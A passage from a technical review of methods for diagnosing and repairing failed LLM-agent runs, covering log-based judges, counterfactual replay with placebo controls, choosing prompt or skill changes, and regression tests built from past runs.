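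Sharma and colleagues argue that such violations still matter because a careless procedure can cause harm next time. For example, o4-mini skipped a required identity check in seven instances. But they warn that developers will stop paying attention if every lapse in style triggers an alert, and that one mistake can break several overlapping rules. They suggest ranking violations by severity and merging duplicates. AgentRx reduces the problem by examining only failed runs and letting the judge dismiss violations.

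### Failures of judgement

Rules work best for requirements about order and prerequisites. In *VIGIL* (2026), a rule checker missed 3 of 72 real violations, while an LLM judge with the same rules and traces missed 24. It is harder to write rules against bad judgement. In one Magentic-One run, the annotators objected to the orchestrator's plan to get information by email, which was a poor strategy but broke no obvious rule. AgentRx's judge can still notice such a mistake in the run itself, but the log won't help it.

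AgentRx's accuracy on τ-bench depended heavily on the kind of mistake. Including the violations raised accuracy on intent–plan misalignment from 5.6% to 61.1%. Such plans often contradict the policy, as when an agent assumed it could cancel one item of a pending order and cancelled the whole order. But under-specified requests made up 13 of the 39 runs, and AgentRx labelled none of them correctly, with or without violations. In one, the customer's instructions called for a black lamp without saying which of several. The refund failure belongs to the same category, so AgentRx might well have found step 4 but given the wrong reason for it.

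A team that sets its priorities by counting such labels could therefore overlook its most common problem. Using several judges may not fix this, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that LLM judges can disagree on detailed causes even with identical inputs and definitions.

### Cost per run

At the GPT-5 prices Barke and colleagues assumed, the judge alone costs $0.05 per run and AgentRx with one-shot constraints costs $0.18, about 81% of which goes to generating the constraints. They recommend cheaper modes for large-scale monitoring and reserve the more expensive step-by-step generation for detailed debugging.

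One-shot AgentRx would cost $1,800 a day to run on all 10,000 of the shop's requests, or $1.80 to run on only the ten that fail, though the shop would have to find those first. AgentPex costs about $0.019 per run, or $190 a day for all requests, partly because it uses a smaller model. But when Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex's score for one group of rules to detect failures, a threshold of 65 out of 100 caught only 48% of the failed runs.

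## Rerunning failed runs to test a diagnosis

AgentRx reads the log of a failed run and names a step, as do most of the methods that researchers have tried on Who&When. The named step is only a hypothesis. It implies that the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently there, and the log can't confirm this because it contains only the run that failed. An engineer can test the hypothesis by replay:

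1. Restore the state just before the suspected step, including the conversation, the agent's memory and the data its tools can reach.
2. Replace the step with a corrected one.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own.
4. Compare the outcome with what happens when the original step stays in place.

In the refund run, restarting at step 4 with order 1187 should lead to a refund.

A successful replay shows that a change at this step is enough to fix the run, but it doesn't prove that the step was wrong. An engineer could also insert a reminder at step 6 to check the customer's other order. The run would probably then end in a refund, even though the agent's reasoning at step 6 was sound given the information it had.

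### Testing suspected steps with DoVer

*DoVer* automates this test for systems of several agents. It splits a failed run into trials, each of which starts when the system makes a new plan. For each trial, a language model names a suspected step and writes an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to its instructions to another agent. The system then loads the state saved before that step and continues from there with the edit in place. Each edit gets three reruns, and the results place the hypothesis in one of four groups:

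- **Validated:** at least two of the three reruns succeed.
- **Partially validated:** fewer than two succeed, but at least two carry out the edit and get further through the task, by about one milestone out of five.
- **Refuted:** at least two carry out the edit without getting that much further.
- **Inconclusive:** everything else, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit.

The results below are for Magentic-One running on GPT-4o:

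| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

In one refuted case, the hypothesis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already opened, and the run failed again. In one inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction for the same agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits could solve three of the inconclusive cases. A failed repair can therefore point to a missing capability even when it provides little evidence about the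 suspected step.

### Minimal repairs with CausalFlow

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for runs by a single agent. It goes through the candidate steps rather than starting from a suspected one, and a language model writes three small corrections for each. A step receives a causal responsibility score of 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. CausalFlow keeps the successful correction that changes the least text. Two more model calls then criticise the attribution, and CausalFlow drops steps with too little agreement. Each remaining repair pairs the wrong step with its corrected version. A company could use these pairs to rescue the run or to train a model.

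Bonagiri and colleagues tested CausalFlow on more than 3,000 problems in four domains. It turned 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%, into what they call validated minimal repairs.

| Domain | Failed runs | Repaired | How CausalFlow determined the new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | A model predicted it |
| Python programming | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | Tests ran on the code |
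| Questions requiring web search | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | A model predicted it |
| Medical browsing | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | A model predicted it |

Of the 555 repairs described as validated, 354 (64%) were never rerun after the correction. Instead, a model predicted whether the run would now succeed. Programming is the only domain with real execution, and a simpler method, Self-Refine, did better there. It has a model criticise and rewrite its own answer, and it repaired 80.3% of its failures, though with larger edits. The published programming counts are also inconsistent, since the 523 passes and 488 failures total 1,011, more than the 947 problems listed.

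In mathematics, some of the failures came from CausalFlow's requirement that its agent write each step in a structured form. This lowered the agent's initial accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for the same model answering directly. The repairs brought accuracy back to 88.1%.

### How often a useless edit passes

Because agents sample their outputs, a run can succeed the second time for reasons unrelated to the edit. Suppose a plain rerun succeeds 30% of the time, and an engineer tests an edit that has no effect at all. The chance that at least two of three reruns succeed is

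3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216,

or about 22%. If the engineer tests useless edits at ten steps, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.216)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91.

The engineer would almost certainly appear to find a cause. Accepting an edit after one success in three reruns is riskier still, because a single useless edit would then pass 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. CausalFlow also requires only one success in three attempts, but each attempt uses a different edit, and running tests on finished code involves no sampling.

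The risk depends heavily on how often a plain rerun succeeds:

| Plain rerun succeeds | One useless edit passes two out of three | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 25% |
| 30% | 22% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 97% | Almost 100% |

An agent that picks the wrong order in one run out of ten belongs in the last row. If an engineer corrected the harmless error in the month at step 2 and let the agent continue, the agent would choose an order again and usually pick the right one. The engineer might then wrongly conclude that the month had caused the refusal.

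### Repair or resample?

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 200 web tasks with three agent frameworks and collected 536 failures. They then tested three repair methods, allowing each up to three complete reruns of every failed task. Plain reruns repaired 6.90% of the failures. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.29%, and adding a critic's advice repaired 3.73%, so the feedback gave no advantage over plain reruns.

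Luan and colleagues also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. This happened even though the model ran at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to make its output as repeatable as possible. A rerun could pass without a sound basis for its answer. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. In a plain rerun, the agent gave the accepted figure of 30% but wrote that it had relied on general historical patterns because it lacked the observations.

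Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to distinguish reruns that succeed because of a repair from those that succeed by chance. It holds the steps before the repair fixed. During the original run, it records every request to a model or tool and every result. To replay the run, it restarts the agent system and answers each request from the record, after checking that the request has the same position and content as before. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops. At the chosen step, SymTrace adds a repair instruction and lets the models and tools respond live from then on.

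Without a repair, SymTrace reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for complete reruns. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse two or three recorded events, and 26 points when it could reuse at least nine.

The researchers then used rules and an LLM judge to find a suspicious step, and told the system what looked wrong there. Intervening once in this way repaired 20.15% of the failures. Intervening once at a random step, with only a general request to check the work, repaired 3.73%. The gap is strong evidence that the targeted repairs weren't mostly luck. But the two methods differed in both the step and the advice, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

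If every failure had the same chance of success on each plain rerun, the 6.90% success rate within three tries would imply about 2.4% per try. A useless edit would then pass the two-out-of-three rule only about 0.2% of the time. Chance repairs are therefore a minor problem for tasks that an agent nearly always fails, but a serious one when failures are intermittent.

Other experiments suggest that the second kind is common. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gave agents two more attempts at 124 tasks they had failed. Only 78 of the failures were systematic, which the paper defines as failing at least two of the three attempts.

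### Comparing the edit with the original step

The calculation calls for a control that gives the agent the same second chance without the correction. The engineer restores the same state, replays the original action, and lets the agent continue as often as with the edit. The effect of the edit is then

net gain = success rate with the edit − success rate with the original action.

Suppose the refund agent almost never reconsiders an order once it has requested the policy for it. Success rates for the refund run might look like this (the figures are invented):

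| Step corrected | With the edit | With the original action | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, purchase month | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Step 4, choice of order | 95% | 5% | 90 points |

Both edits would pass a two-out-of-three rule, but only the edit at step 4 has an effect.

Canale and Soulis call this control a paired placebo and use it to score how well models diagnose failures. Their test environment simulates the back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. The model under test reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from that action and five times from its own. The researchers kept only the 62 failures in which the agent's own action rarely led to success. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, achieved an average net gain of 51.3 points, though its lead over the others wasn't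 statistically reliable. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

Testing an edit on a single failure takes more than five reruns of each version, with and without the edit. If the edit raises the true success rate from 30% to 70%, the standard error of the measured difference is √(0.42 / n), where n is the number of reruns of each version. That is 29 points with five reruns, which is large relative to the 40-point effect, and 14 points with 20. An engineer who tries many edits should also retest the best one on fresh reruns, because luck probably inflated its first score.

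Replaying the original action shows whether the step matters. To test whether the diagnosis itself helps, the engineer can also compare the edit with a retry in which the agent chooses its action again without advice. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), rolling the agent back and letting it retry gave a recovery rate of 16%. Telling it which check had failed raised the rate to 45%. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses retries for attribution instead, having the agent redo a step many times and measuring how much the distribution of outcomes shifts.

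### Repairs that suit one model but not another

To save time or money, a company might let a different model test the repairs. But a stronger model can succeed after a correction that doesn't fix the company's agent, or succeed without the correction. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured how much benefit is lost through this substitution. They collected failed runs by small open models, prepared a fixed set of possible repairs for each run, and measured the net gain of every repair when the original agent carried it out. They could then compare the repair chosen using another model's reruns with the one chosen using the agent's own.

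In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the agent ran on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. When the 14-billion-parameter version tested the repairs instead, the chosen repair raised the agent's success rate by 25 percentage points less than the one chosen from the agent's own reruns. Extra testing by the larger model barely helped, as twenty reruns per repair led to choices about as good as those based on a single rerun by the agent.

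The two models sometimes needed different repairs. In one run, the best repair for the smaller model was going to the fridge at the start. The larger model already succeeded from that point without help and benefited most from the same action at step 20. On 37 runs where the best repair had differed between the models, fresh reruns confirmed that each model did better on average with its own best repair.

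Even a newer version of the same agent, trained for one round on successful repairs, was a poor substitute for the original in reruns. The original agent did 55 to 60 points worse with repairs chosen by rerunning the newer version. The newer version no longer needed help at most of the places where the original did, so rerunning it gave little indication of which repairs were useful.

Running the agent itself at temperature 0 to make replays more repeatable also led to worse choices of repair, by 8 to 13 points in ALFWorld. Liao and Liang recommend testing repairs with the exact agent that will carry them out. A few reruns are usually enough, since choices based on three reruns per repair were only about two points worse than those based on five.

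The loss from using a substitute model depends on how much choosing with reruns can gain. On τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, choosing with the agent's own reruns beat a random choice by only 10 points, and using a substitute model lost about three points. In half of the reruns there, the agent succeeded after repeating its original action (the 50% row in the table above). All the agents in the study used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the losses may be different for today's strongest models.

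### Agents that recover on their own

An agent may also correct a mistake without any repair. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) studied agents that answer a question through a series of searches, each of which can build on the last. They changed a fact in the results of one search and let the agent continue. If a later search supplied the right information and the agent answered correctly, they counted the run as recovered and left it out of the attribution test, because there was no failure to explain.

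For the runs that still failed, they compared two kinds of replay. Both repaired one search at a time, starting with the earliest, and looked for a repair that led to the right answer. One kept all the other searches as they were and asked for a new answer, while the other let the agent redo everything after the repaired search. In 51 failed runs where the planted error was in the second search, keeping the other searches found the error 59% of the time, and letting the agent redo the later steps found it only 14% of the time.

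A likely reason is that redoing the later searches also removed the planted error. If the replay started from the first search, which was already correct, the agent would rerun the second search and get clean results. Repairing the first search would then seem to have produced the right answer, just as correcting the month can seem to fix the refund run. Replaying the first search unchanged would have exposed the wrong diagnosis.

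Keeping the later steps fixed avoids this problem but makes the test less realistic, since a real agent would react to the corrected result. In this study, it also wasn't clearly better than having an LLM judge read the log. The judge found the error in 49% of the same runs, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The judge and both replay methods had access to the correct answer, which a company often lacks.

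### Whether a correct diagnosis is enough

*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents benefit from a diagnosis that people have already checked. It used 270 failed runs in which agents operated a computer or acted in a simulated home. Five models resumed each run just before the original error. In one condition, the models received the error's location and type. In the other, they also received the evidence for the diagnosis and an account of how the error had spread.

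The models recovered 30.9% of the runs with the basic diagnosis and 31.9% with the detailed one, a difference of 14 runs out of 1,350. The extra detail helped a little when the diagnosis depended on images (2.5 points) and not at all when text was enough (−0.6 points). For the image-dependent failures, adding only the evidence worked slightly better than adding all the extra detail. Every condition included at least the location and type of the error, so the results don't show how many runs the models would have recovered with no diagnosis.

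About two-thirds of the attempts failed despite a correct diagnosis. In one task, the agent had picked up a plate instead of the plum it was supposed to move. The new agent received a diagnosis describing this mistake but moved the plate anyway. In another, the agent had kept trying to pick up a can in the wrong place. The new agent found the can but put it in a drawer instead of on the counter. A failed replay is therefore weak evidence against a diagnosis unless the engineer checks that the agent carried out the correction and made no new mistake.

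### What blocks replay in production

The experiments above mostly use tasks that researchers can restart, whereas a deployed agent changes external systems. If the shop replayed the refund run three times on its live system with the right order, it could pay the customer three times and send three confirmation emails. To avoid this, the shop needs a sandbox with a copy of the order database and stand-ins for the payment and email tools. If the agent talks to the customer during the run, a person or program also has to play the customer.

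Luan and colleagues point out that a replay using recorded results can return the stored message that an agent created a record, but doesn't create the record again. A later step that looks for the record will fail. The shop also has to restore the database, or safely repeat the change in a copy. Outside services can't always be restored. In one of the researchers' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request it had accepted during the original run.

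A restored state can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. They restored each state several times and continued with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference.

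The differences didn't change the final grade in any of these cases, so their effect on a real diagnosis is unknown. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who uses replay to find the cause of a failure should first replay the run unedited and report how closely the replay matches the original. None of the earlier replay methods they list, including *DoVer* and CausalFlow, reports this measurement.

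Many companies couldn't start such a test from the logs they have. *DoVer* could not replay the published Who&When logs, which contain only messages, and had to run the tasks again while saving the full state at each step. Adding that ability to the two agent frameworks took considerable engineering work.

The model may also have changed. A provider can withdraw a version or update a model without changing its name. Luan and colleagues recorded the name of the model they requested but couldn't verify which version had responded. Once the original version is gone, a replay can't show what caused the old failure, but it can still show whether the current agent fails in the same situation. That is often what the company needs to know before it spends time on a repair.

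Cost is the remaining obstacle. Suppose the shop tests three edits at each of the refund run's eight steps, with five reruns per edit and five unedited reruns per step. One failure then requires

8 × (3 × 5 + 5) = 160 partial runs.

With ten failures a day, that makes 1,600 partial runs, compared with 10,000 ordinary requests. Testing one edit at one suspected step takes ten partial runs per failure, or 100 a day. Attribution from the log is often wrong about the exact step, but it can reduce the number of steps to test. In Luan and colleagues' experiment, targeted interventions took 10 to 15 model calls per successful repair, depending on the framework, while plain reruns took 23 to 36.

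A company can also replay a single decision without carrying out any later actions. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) does this to test changes to how a harness manages an agent's context. It restores the input at one point, edits it, and checks whether the model decides better. For the refund run, the shop could add product names to the lookup result and count how often the model picks order 1187. Each attempt takes one model call and issues no refund, but the test works only if someone already knows the right choice, and it can't show whether the agent would have finished the task.

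## From a failed step to a change in prompts, skills or tools

Replay can confirm that the refund agent failed because it picked order 1041 at step 4, but nobody can edit a step that has already happened. The shop can only change the parts of the agent that later runs will use, such as prompts, tools, settings and skills (reusable written procedures for one kind of task). Several changes might have prevented the wrong choice or limited the damage:

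| Part | Possible change | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup tool | Return product names with the order numbers | Longer results on every lookup |
| Prompt | Ask the customer whenever there are several orders | Needless questions when the request is clear |
| Refund skill | Compare each order with the customer's description | Little use unless the lookup returns product names |
| Harness setting | Require approval before the agent closes a ticket | Slower replies, and the reviewer may miss the mistake |

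Knowing that step 4 was the decisive error doesn't tell the shop which of these changes to make.

### Predicting which change will help

*DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which part of an agent to change. The method uses a registry of editable parts, each with a version and at least one replacement prepared in advance. It attributes a failure to the part whose replacement should improve the outcome most. A replacement's effect is positive if it makes success more likely and negative if it makes success less likely.

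Because one change can alter the effect of another, DAAF averages over the orders in which an engineer could make them:

effect of part c = average over orders of [R(P with c) − R(P)]

P is the set of parts replaced before c, and R is the success rate. As an invented example, suppose the refund agent correctly handles 50% of requests from customers with several orders. Product names alone raise this to 80%, the new skill alone leaves it at 50%, and both together raise it to 95%.

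| Order of changes | Effect of product names | Effect of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Names, then skill | +30 points | +15 points |
| Skill, then names | +45 points | 0 points |
| Average | +37.5 points | +7.5 points |

An engineer who tested the skill by itself would wrongly discard it.

To get training labels, Yuan and colleagues made the replacements and ran the agent on telecom customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, whose evaluator automatically checks whether the agent succeeded. The agent had five replaceable parts: two prompt texts, a policy document, a setting for parallel tool calls and a support procedure. For each of 220 training tasks, the researchers drew two random orders in which to replace the parts. They ran the task before any replacement and again after each of the five, and repeated the whole process once, for a total of 220 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 5,280 runs. A small model then learned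 to predict the effects of the replacements from the text of the request, the run, the part and its replacement.

DAAF diagnoses a new run using its record, the registry and any available signs of failure, such as tool errors, user complaints or disagreement between repeated runs. It doesn't need a replay or the evaluator's verdict. It recommends one replacement, recommends no change or leaves the case unresolved.

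The researchers tested it on 114 new tasks, of which the unmodified agent had failed 83:

| Method | Picked a replacement that works | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Final success, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun without changes | – | 12.0% | – | 28.7% |
| Language model choosing from the registry | 41.0% | 35.7% | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| DAAF | 80.7% | 62.7% | 3.2% | 71.9% |

Much of this gain may come from one good replacement rather than from diagnosing each case. DAAF's combined score for detection and attribution, 68.02%, fits the other figures only if the detector flagged all 114 runs, including the 31 successes. Given one failed and one successful run, the detector rated the failed one as more suspicious only 56% of the time. In the training runs, replacing the support procedure alone changed the outcome in 52% of comparisons, while no other single replacement did so in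 more than about 1%. The main comparison doesn't include a rule that always replaces the support procedure, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis adds. If one change helps nearly every request, a company should make it for all of them.

The evidence that changes interact is more useful. The four replacements that had almost no effect alone changed the outcome in 21% to 31% of comparisons once other parts had changed. Each comparison is between two single runs, so some of these differences will be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues predicted from the training data that a revised instruction prompt would be the best second change, and adding it raised the share of repaired failures from 62.7% to 81.5%.

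### Writing a patch and testing it again

DAAF can only choose among replacements that already exist. RESKILL, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RESKILL*, present, writes its own patches to an agent's skills. It works in a cycle:

1. A language model reads the failed run and writes several hypotheses about the cause, all with equal weight.
2. It writes candidate patches and marks which hypotheses each one addresses.
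3. RESKILL applies the patch whose hypotheses have the highest total weight.
4. The agent tries the task again. If it fails, the model revises the hypotheses using the new run, and the cycle repeats.

In one household task, the agent had to cool a mug and place it on the coffee machine. It cooled an egg instead and kept examining the mug without picking it up. The two hypotheses, each weighted 0.5, were that the agent had chosen the wrong object and that it had skipped the pickup. A patch with the instruction to pick up the mug before cooling it addressed both hypotheses and scored 1.0, and the agent succeeded on the retest.

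If the retest had failed, RESKILL would have shifted weight to the problem revealed by the new run. Suppose the agent had picked up the mug but then left the fridge closed. The closed-fridge hypothesis would receive 1.0, the full weight that the failed patch had covered, while an old hypothesis that still fitted the run would keep its 0.5. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 would give the new hypothesis two-thirds of the total.

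RESKILL had the highest success rate in all six combinations of three small models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and two benchmarks, ALFWorld for household tasks and TextCraft for crafting tasks. These rates were measured after up to seven retests per task in ALFWorld and four in TextCraft. On average, RESKILL beat writing one patch directly from each failed run by 3.7 percentage points, or 2.1 points excluding the combination with the largest gap. Writing down hypotheses before a single patch was barely better than writing the patch directly, so naming causes seems to help mainly when the system also compares patches and keeps a record of what failed.

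The comparison includes no reruns without a patch, so some of the successes may be due to chance. RESKILL also retests only the task that failed, so a patch that solved it but broke other tasks would count as a success.

### Finding the change behind many failures

A team that writes one patch per failure also ends up with a long list of narrow rules. AgentFixer, developed at IBM (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026), looks for recurring problems instead. Its fifteen detectors check prompts, inputs and outputs for problems such as contradictory instructions, missing fields or a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. Two further tools look for root causes. One reads the model calls, and the other groups the detectors' findings by agent, type and severity before recommending changes.

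Grouping matters because the detectors are very sensitive. Mulian and colleagues report detection rates of 64% to 88%, and many of the issues did no harm because the model corrected or tolerated them. One recurring problem in IBM's agent system CUGA was a field named "applications" in the input but "available_apps" in the prompt. An engineer can't tell from a single run whether this is a slip or a persistent mismatch, but after seeing it across runs can correct the name once.

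The engineers made such names consistent and rewrote examples in the prompts that contradicted the instructions. They then compared the old and new prompts on 204 web tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code:

| Model | Solved with both | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 12 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium | 74 | 8 | 2 |

The balance is positive for every model, but some tasks probably changed sides by chance.

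Successful runs can also help diagnose failures. Mulian and colleagues paired 26 failed runs with successful runs of the same task by another model. They judged that comparing the two explained the failure better in 12 cases and equally well in the rest. In one case, the diagnosis from the failed run alone was that an agent had not produced a valid final answer, while the comparison revealed a rounding error in the code.

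### A harness that learns from engineers' corrections

OpsHarness applies these ideas to a company's online services. When a service slows down or fails, engineers have to find which of many interdependent components is responsible. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observed in *From General Agents to RCA Experts* that general coding agents such as Codex reason well about such faults but don't know the particular system. Like a new employee, they may investigate a measurement that is always noisy. OpsHarness gives the agent knowledge about the system and revises that knowledge after each batch of diagnoses.

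After an incident, an engineer marks the diagnosis as right or wrong and enters the actual cause. OpsHarness extracts recurring steps from correct runs and stores them as workflows, rules or descriptions of analysis tools. In a wrong run, it looks for the first step that conflicts with the actual cause and turns the correction into an edit, which can add, update or delete a stored item.

Each proposed edit has to pass two checks in a copy of the harness:

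- **On the cases it came from:** accuracy must not fall, token use must not rise by more than about 5%, and at least one of the two must improve.
- **On a separate sample of past cases:** accuracy must not fall, and the same cost limit applies. The sample covers different fault types and periods.

If an edit fails, OpsHarness revises it up to three times and then discards it.

Huang and colleagues describe how this worked over three days at an unnamed large cloud provider. On the first day, OpsHarness examined the monitoring data and recorded how the system stores it. At 12:07 on the second day, an alert went off because lookups in a business service kept failing. OpsHarness proposed three causes in order of likelihood. An engineer found that only the third was right and confirmed it in one line of feedback. A database had failed to synchronise, so the lookups kept reaching empty records.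 At 13:00, OpsHarness turned the chain from database fault to failed lookup into new rules. The rules passed both checks, and an engineer confirmed that they matched the real failure. When the same failure returned on the third day, OpsHarness ranked the right cause first and finished in under two minutes.

An exact repeat is the easiest test of what the harness has learned. A broader test used 88 confirmed anomalies that occurred at the same company while engineers were changing the system. OpsHarness learned from the earliest 80%, and the researchers tested it on the remaining 18 or so. Top-1 accuracy, the share of incidents in which the first proposed cause was correct, averaged 0.74 across six combinations of agent and model, compared with 0.24 for the same agents without OpsHarness.

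The gap is large, but it is based on few incidents from one company, and it combines the effects of the initial setup and the later learning. Huang and colleagues measured the two effects separately on two public benchmarks. The agents alone reached 36.1%, the initial setup raised this to 41.4%, and learning from past cases raised it to 59.0%. Most of the remaining errors involved types of fault that were new to OpsHarness.

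Learning without the second check did more harm than good. Three versions of OpsHarness worked through the benchmarks' training cases in twelve batches. In the last batch, the full system had an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.43 for a version that never changed and 0.33 for one that accepted any edit that helped its source cases. After missing several network faults, this last version adopted an edit that gave more weight to network anomalies. The edit fixed the missed cases, but in the next batch the agent blamed the network for processor and memory faults it had previously diagnosed correctly. The full system rejected 37% of proposed edits. Each round of checking used about 1.55 million tokens, as much as 15 ordinary diagnoses.

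### How one edit can help and harm

Even advice that sounds harmless can have this effect. For *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general rules to the prompts of two small models and tested them on three kinds of task. One was to extract data in a strict format. Another was to answer questions from a given text with citations, and the third was to follow instructions such as a word limit. The table shows how many of 30 cases Qwen 2.5 passed on each:

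| Task | Minimal prompt | With general rules | With a fuller system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answers with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

A team that added the rules to fix extraction would have judged them a success if it tested only extraction, but would have seen almost no change if it looked only at the total. A team is more likely to adopt the fuller prompt by mistake, because the total rises by 15 even though ten fewer answers meet the citation requirements.

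The effect also depends on the model. The same general rules raised Llama 3's score on answers with citations from 19 to 22. With Commey's gentler prompt, which explicitly told the model to respect each task's format and sources, the score fell to 16. Both models are small by current standards, the minimal prompt was weak, and each case ran once. The citation test checks only for citation marks and expected words, not whether the source supports the answer. These effect sizes won't carry over to a modern agent, but a team can't tell from a rule's wording which tasks it will harm.

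Commey recommends running the full test set before every prompt change, then releasing the change to 5% to 10% of traffic for a day or two and reversing it if results worsen.

### Turning past runs into tests

A team can start such a test set with the failures it has already diagnosed. For the refund agent, the first test could present the same request and the same two orders, and pass if the agent chooses order 1187. This would catch a later edit that reintroduced the mistake. But an agent instructed to always choose the newest order would also pass, and it would choose the wrong order whenever a customer wanted to return something older. The test set therefore also needs cases the agent handled correctly, including some in which the older order is the right one.

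In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps up to 64 past runs for each skill, both successful and failed. A language model turns these runs into eight tests. Some check the outcome, some check that a necessary step took place, and others forbid a pattern from an earlier failure. The system accepts a new version of the skill if it passes every test and restores the old version if it fails badly. Otherwise, it returns the failed tests for up to three attempts at repair.

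Checking steps catches damage that may not show in the final answer. In an example from the paper, an edit improves how a search skill ranks passages but drops the step that removes duplicates. The answers stay correct as long as the search returns no duplicates. A test that requires the duplicate-removal step fails immediately, and the repaired skill keeps the new ranking and restores that step.

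Across three benchmarks and four methods of rewriting skills, using the tests raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 percentage points and lowered it on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. On 600 edits made for an audit, half of them harmful, the system missed 11% of the harmful edits and wrongly reversed 8% of the others. On 150 naturally occurring edits, its F1 score, which combines missed regressions and false alarms, was 0.85, compared with 0.72 for rejecting edits based only on past failures.

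The tests have to stay the same during a repair. When Yi and colleagues generated new tests for each repaired version, 24% of the accepted repairs caused a regression, compared with 9% when they kept the same tests.

Tests from past runs have several blind spots:

- **Requests unlike any stored run:** an old task that no test covered lost accuracy after 18% of accepted edits, compared with 4% for covered tasks.
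- **Changes to several parts at once:** each skill can pass its own tests while the combination fails. In a stress test, even joint checks caught only 52% of the breakages when five skills changed together.
- **Effects outside the conversation:** the tests start from a clean state each time, so they are poor at judging irreversible actions such as closing a ticket. F1 fell to 0.61 on edits involving these.
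- **Old mistakes that look like successes:** if the shop had stored the refusal as a correct outcome, the test would block the very edit that fixes it. When Yi and colleagues planted such errors, the tests blocked 31% of correct fixes. Removing a test once a verified answer contradicted it lowered this to 8%.

For the refund run, a person still has to write the expected answer, because the shop's own records show nothing wrong.

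### Removing fixes that are no longer needed

Fixes accumulate, and some remain after they are no longer needed. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) covers six weeks of coding agents' work in a personal collection of documents and scripts. The written rules for the agents grew from 4,921 to 15,122 words, despite one thorough pruning. Some fixes caused new faults. A guard against destructive commands blocked a harmless edit that quoted one, and a timer meant to keep files up to date sometimes created conflicts while an agent was working.

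Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five old failures with and without their fixes, three times each. On a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. Two of these three cases are weak evidence that the newer model doesn't need the fix, because the agent either never reached the situation the fix was meant to handle or still had another rule against the mistake. In the third, the fix was a written rule to read the newest entry in a log first, which the newer model did without being told.

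In the fourth failure, the agent added a skill without updating the number of skills stated in other documents. This happened every time without the fix, an automatic check that blocked the change until the numbers matched. With the check, it did not happen in either of the two runs that attempted the task, but a written rule about estimating working time made no difference to an older model. These are tiny samples from one person's files, but they suggest using code for any requirement that code can check.

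All 30 replays on the newer model took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends noting which model made each rule necessary and testing the rule again after an upgrade. The refund shop could also retest its instructions after changing its lookup tool. If the agent picks the right order from the product names alone, the shop can remove the instruction to ask about every second order.

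## How Meituan finds failures in its live customer-service traffic

Repairs and regression tests start from a known failure. In live traffic, a company first has to find its failures among a much larger number of good conversations.

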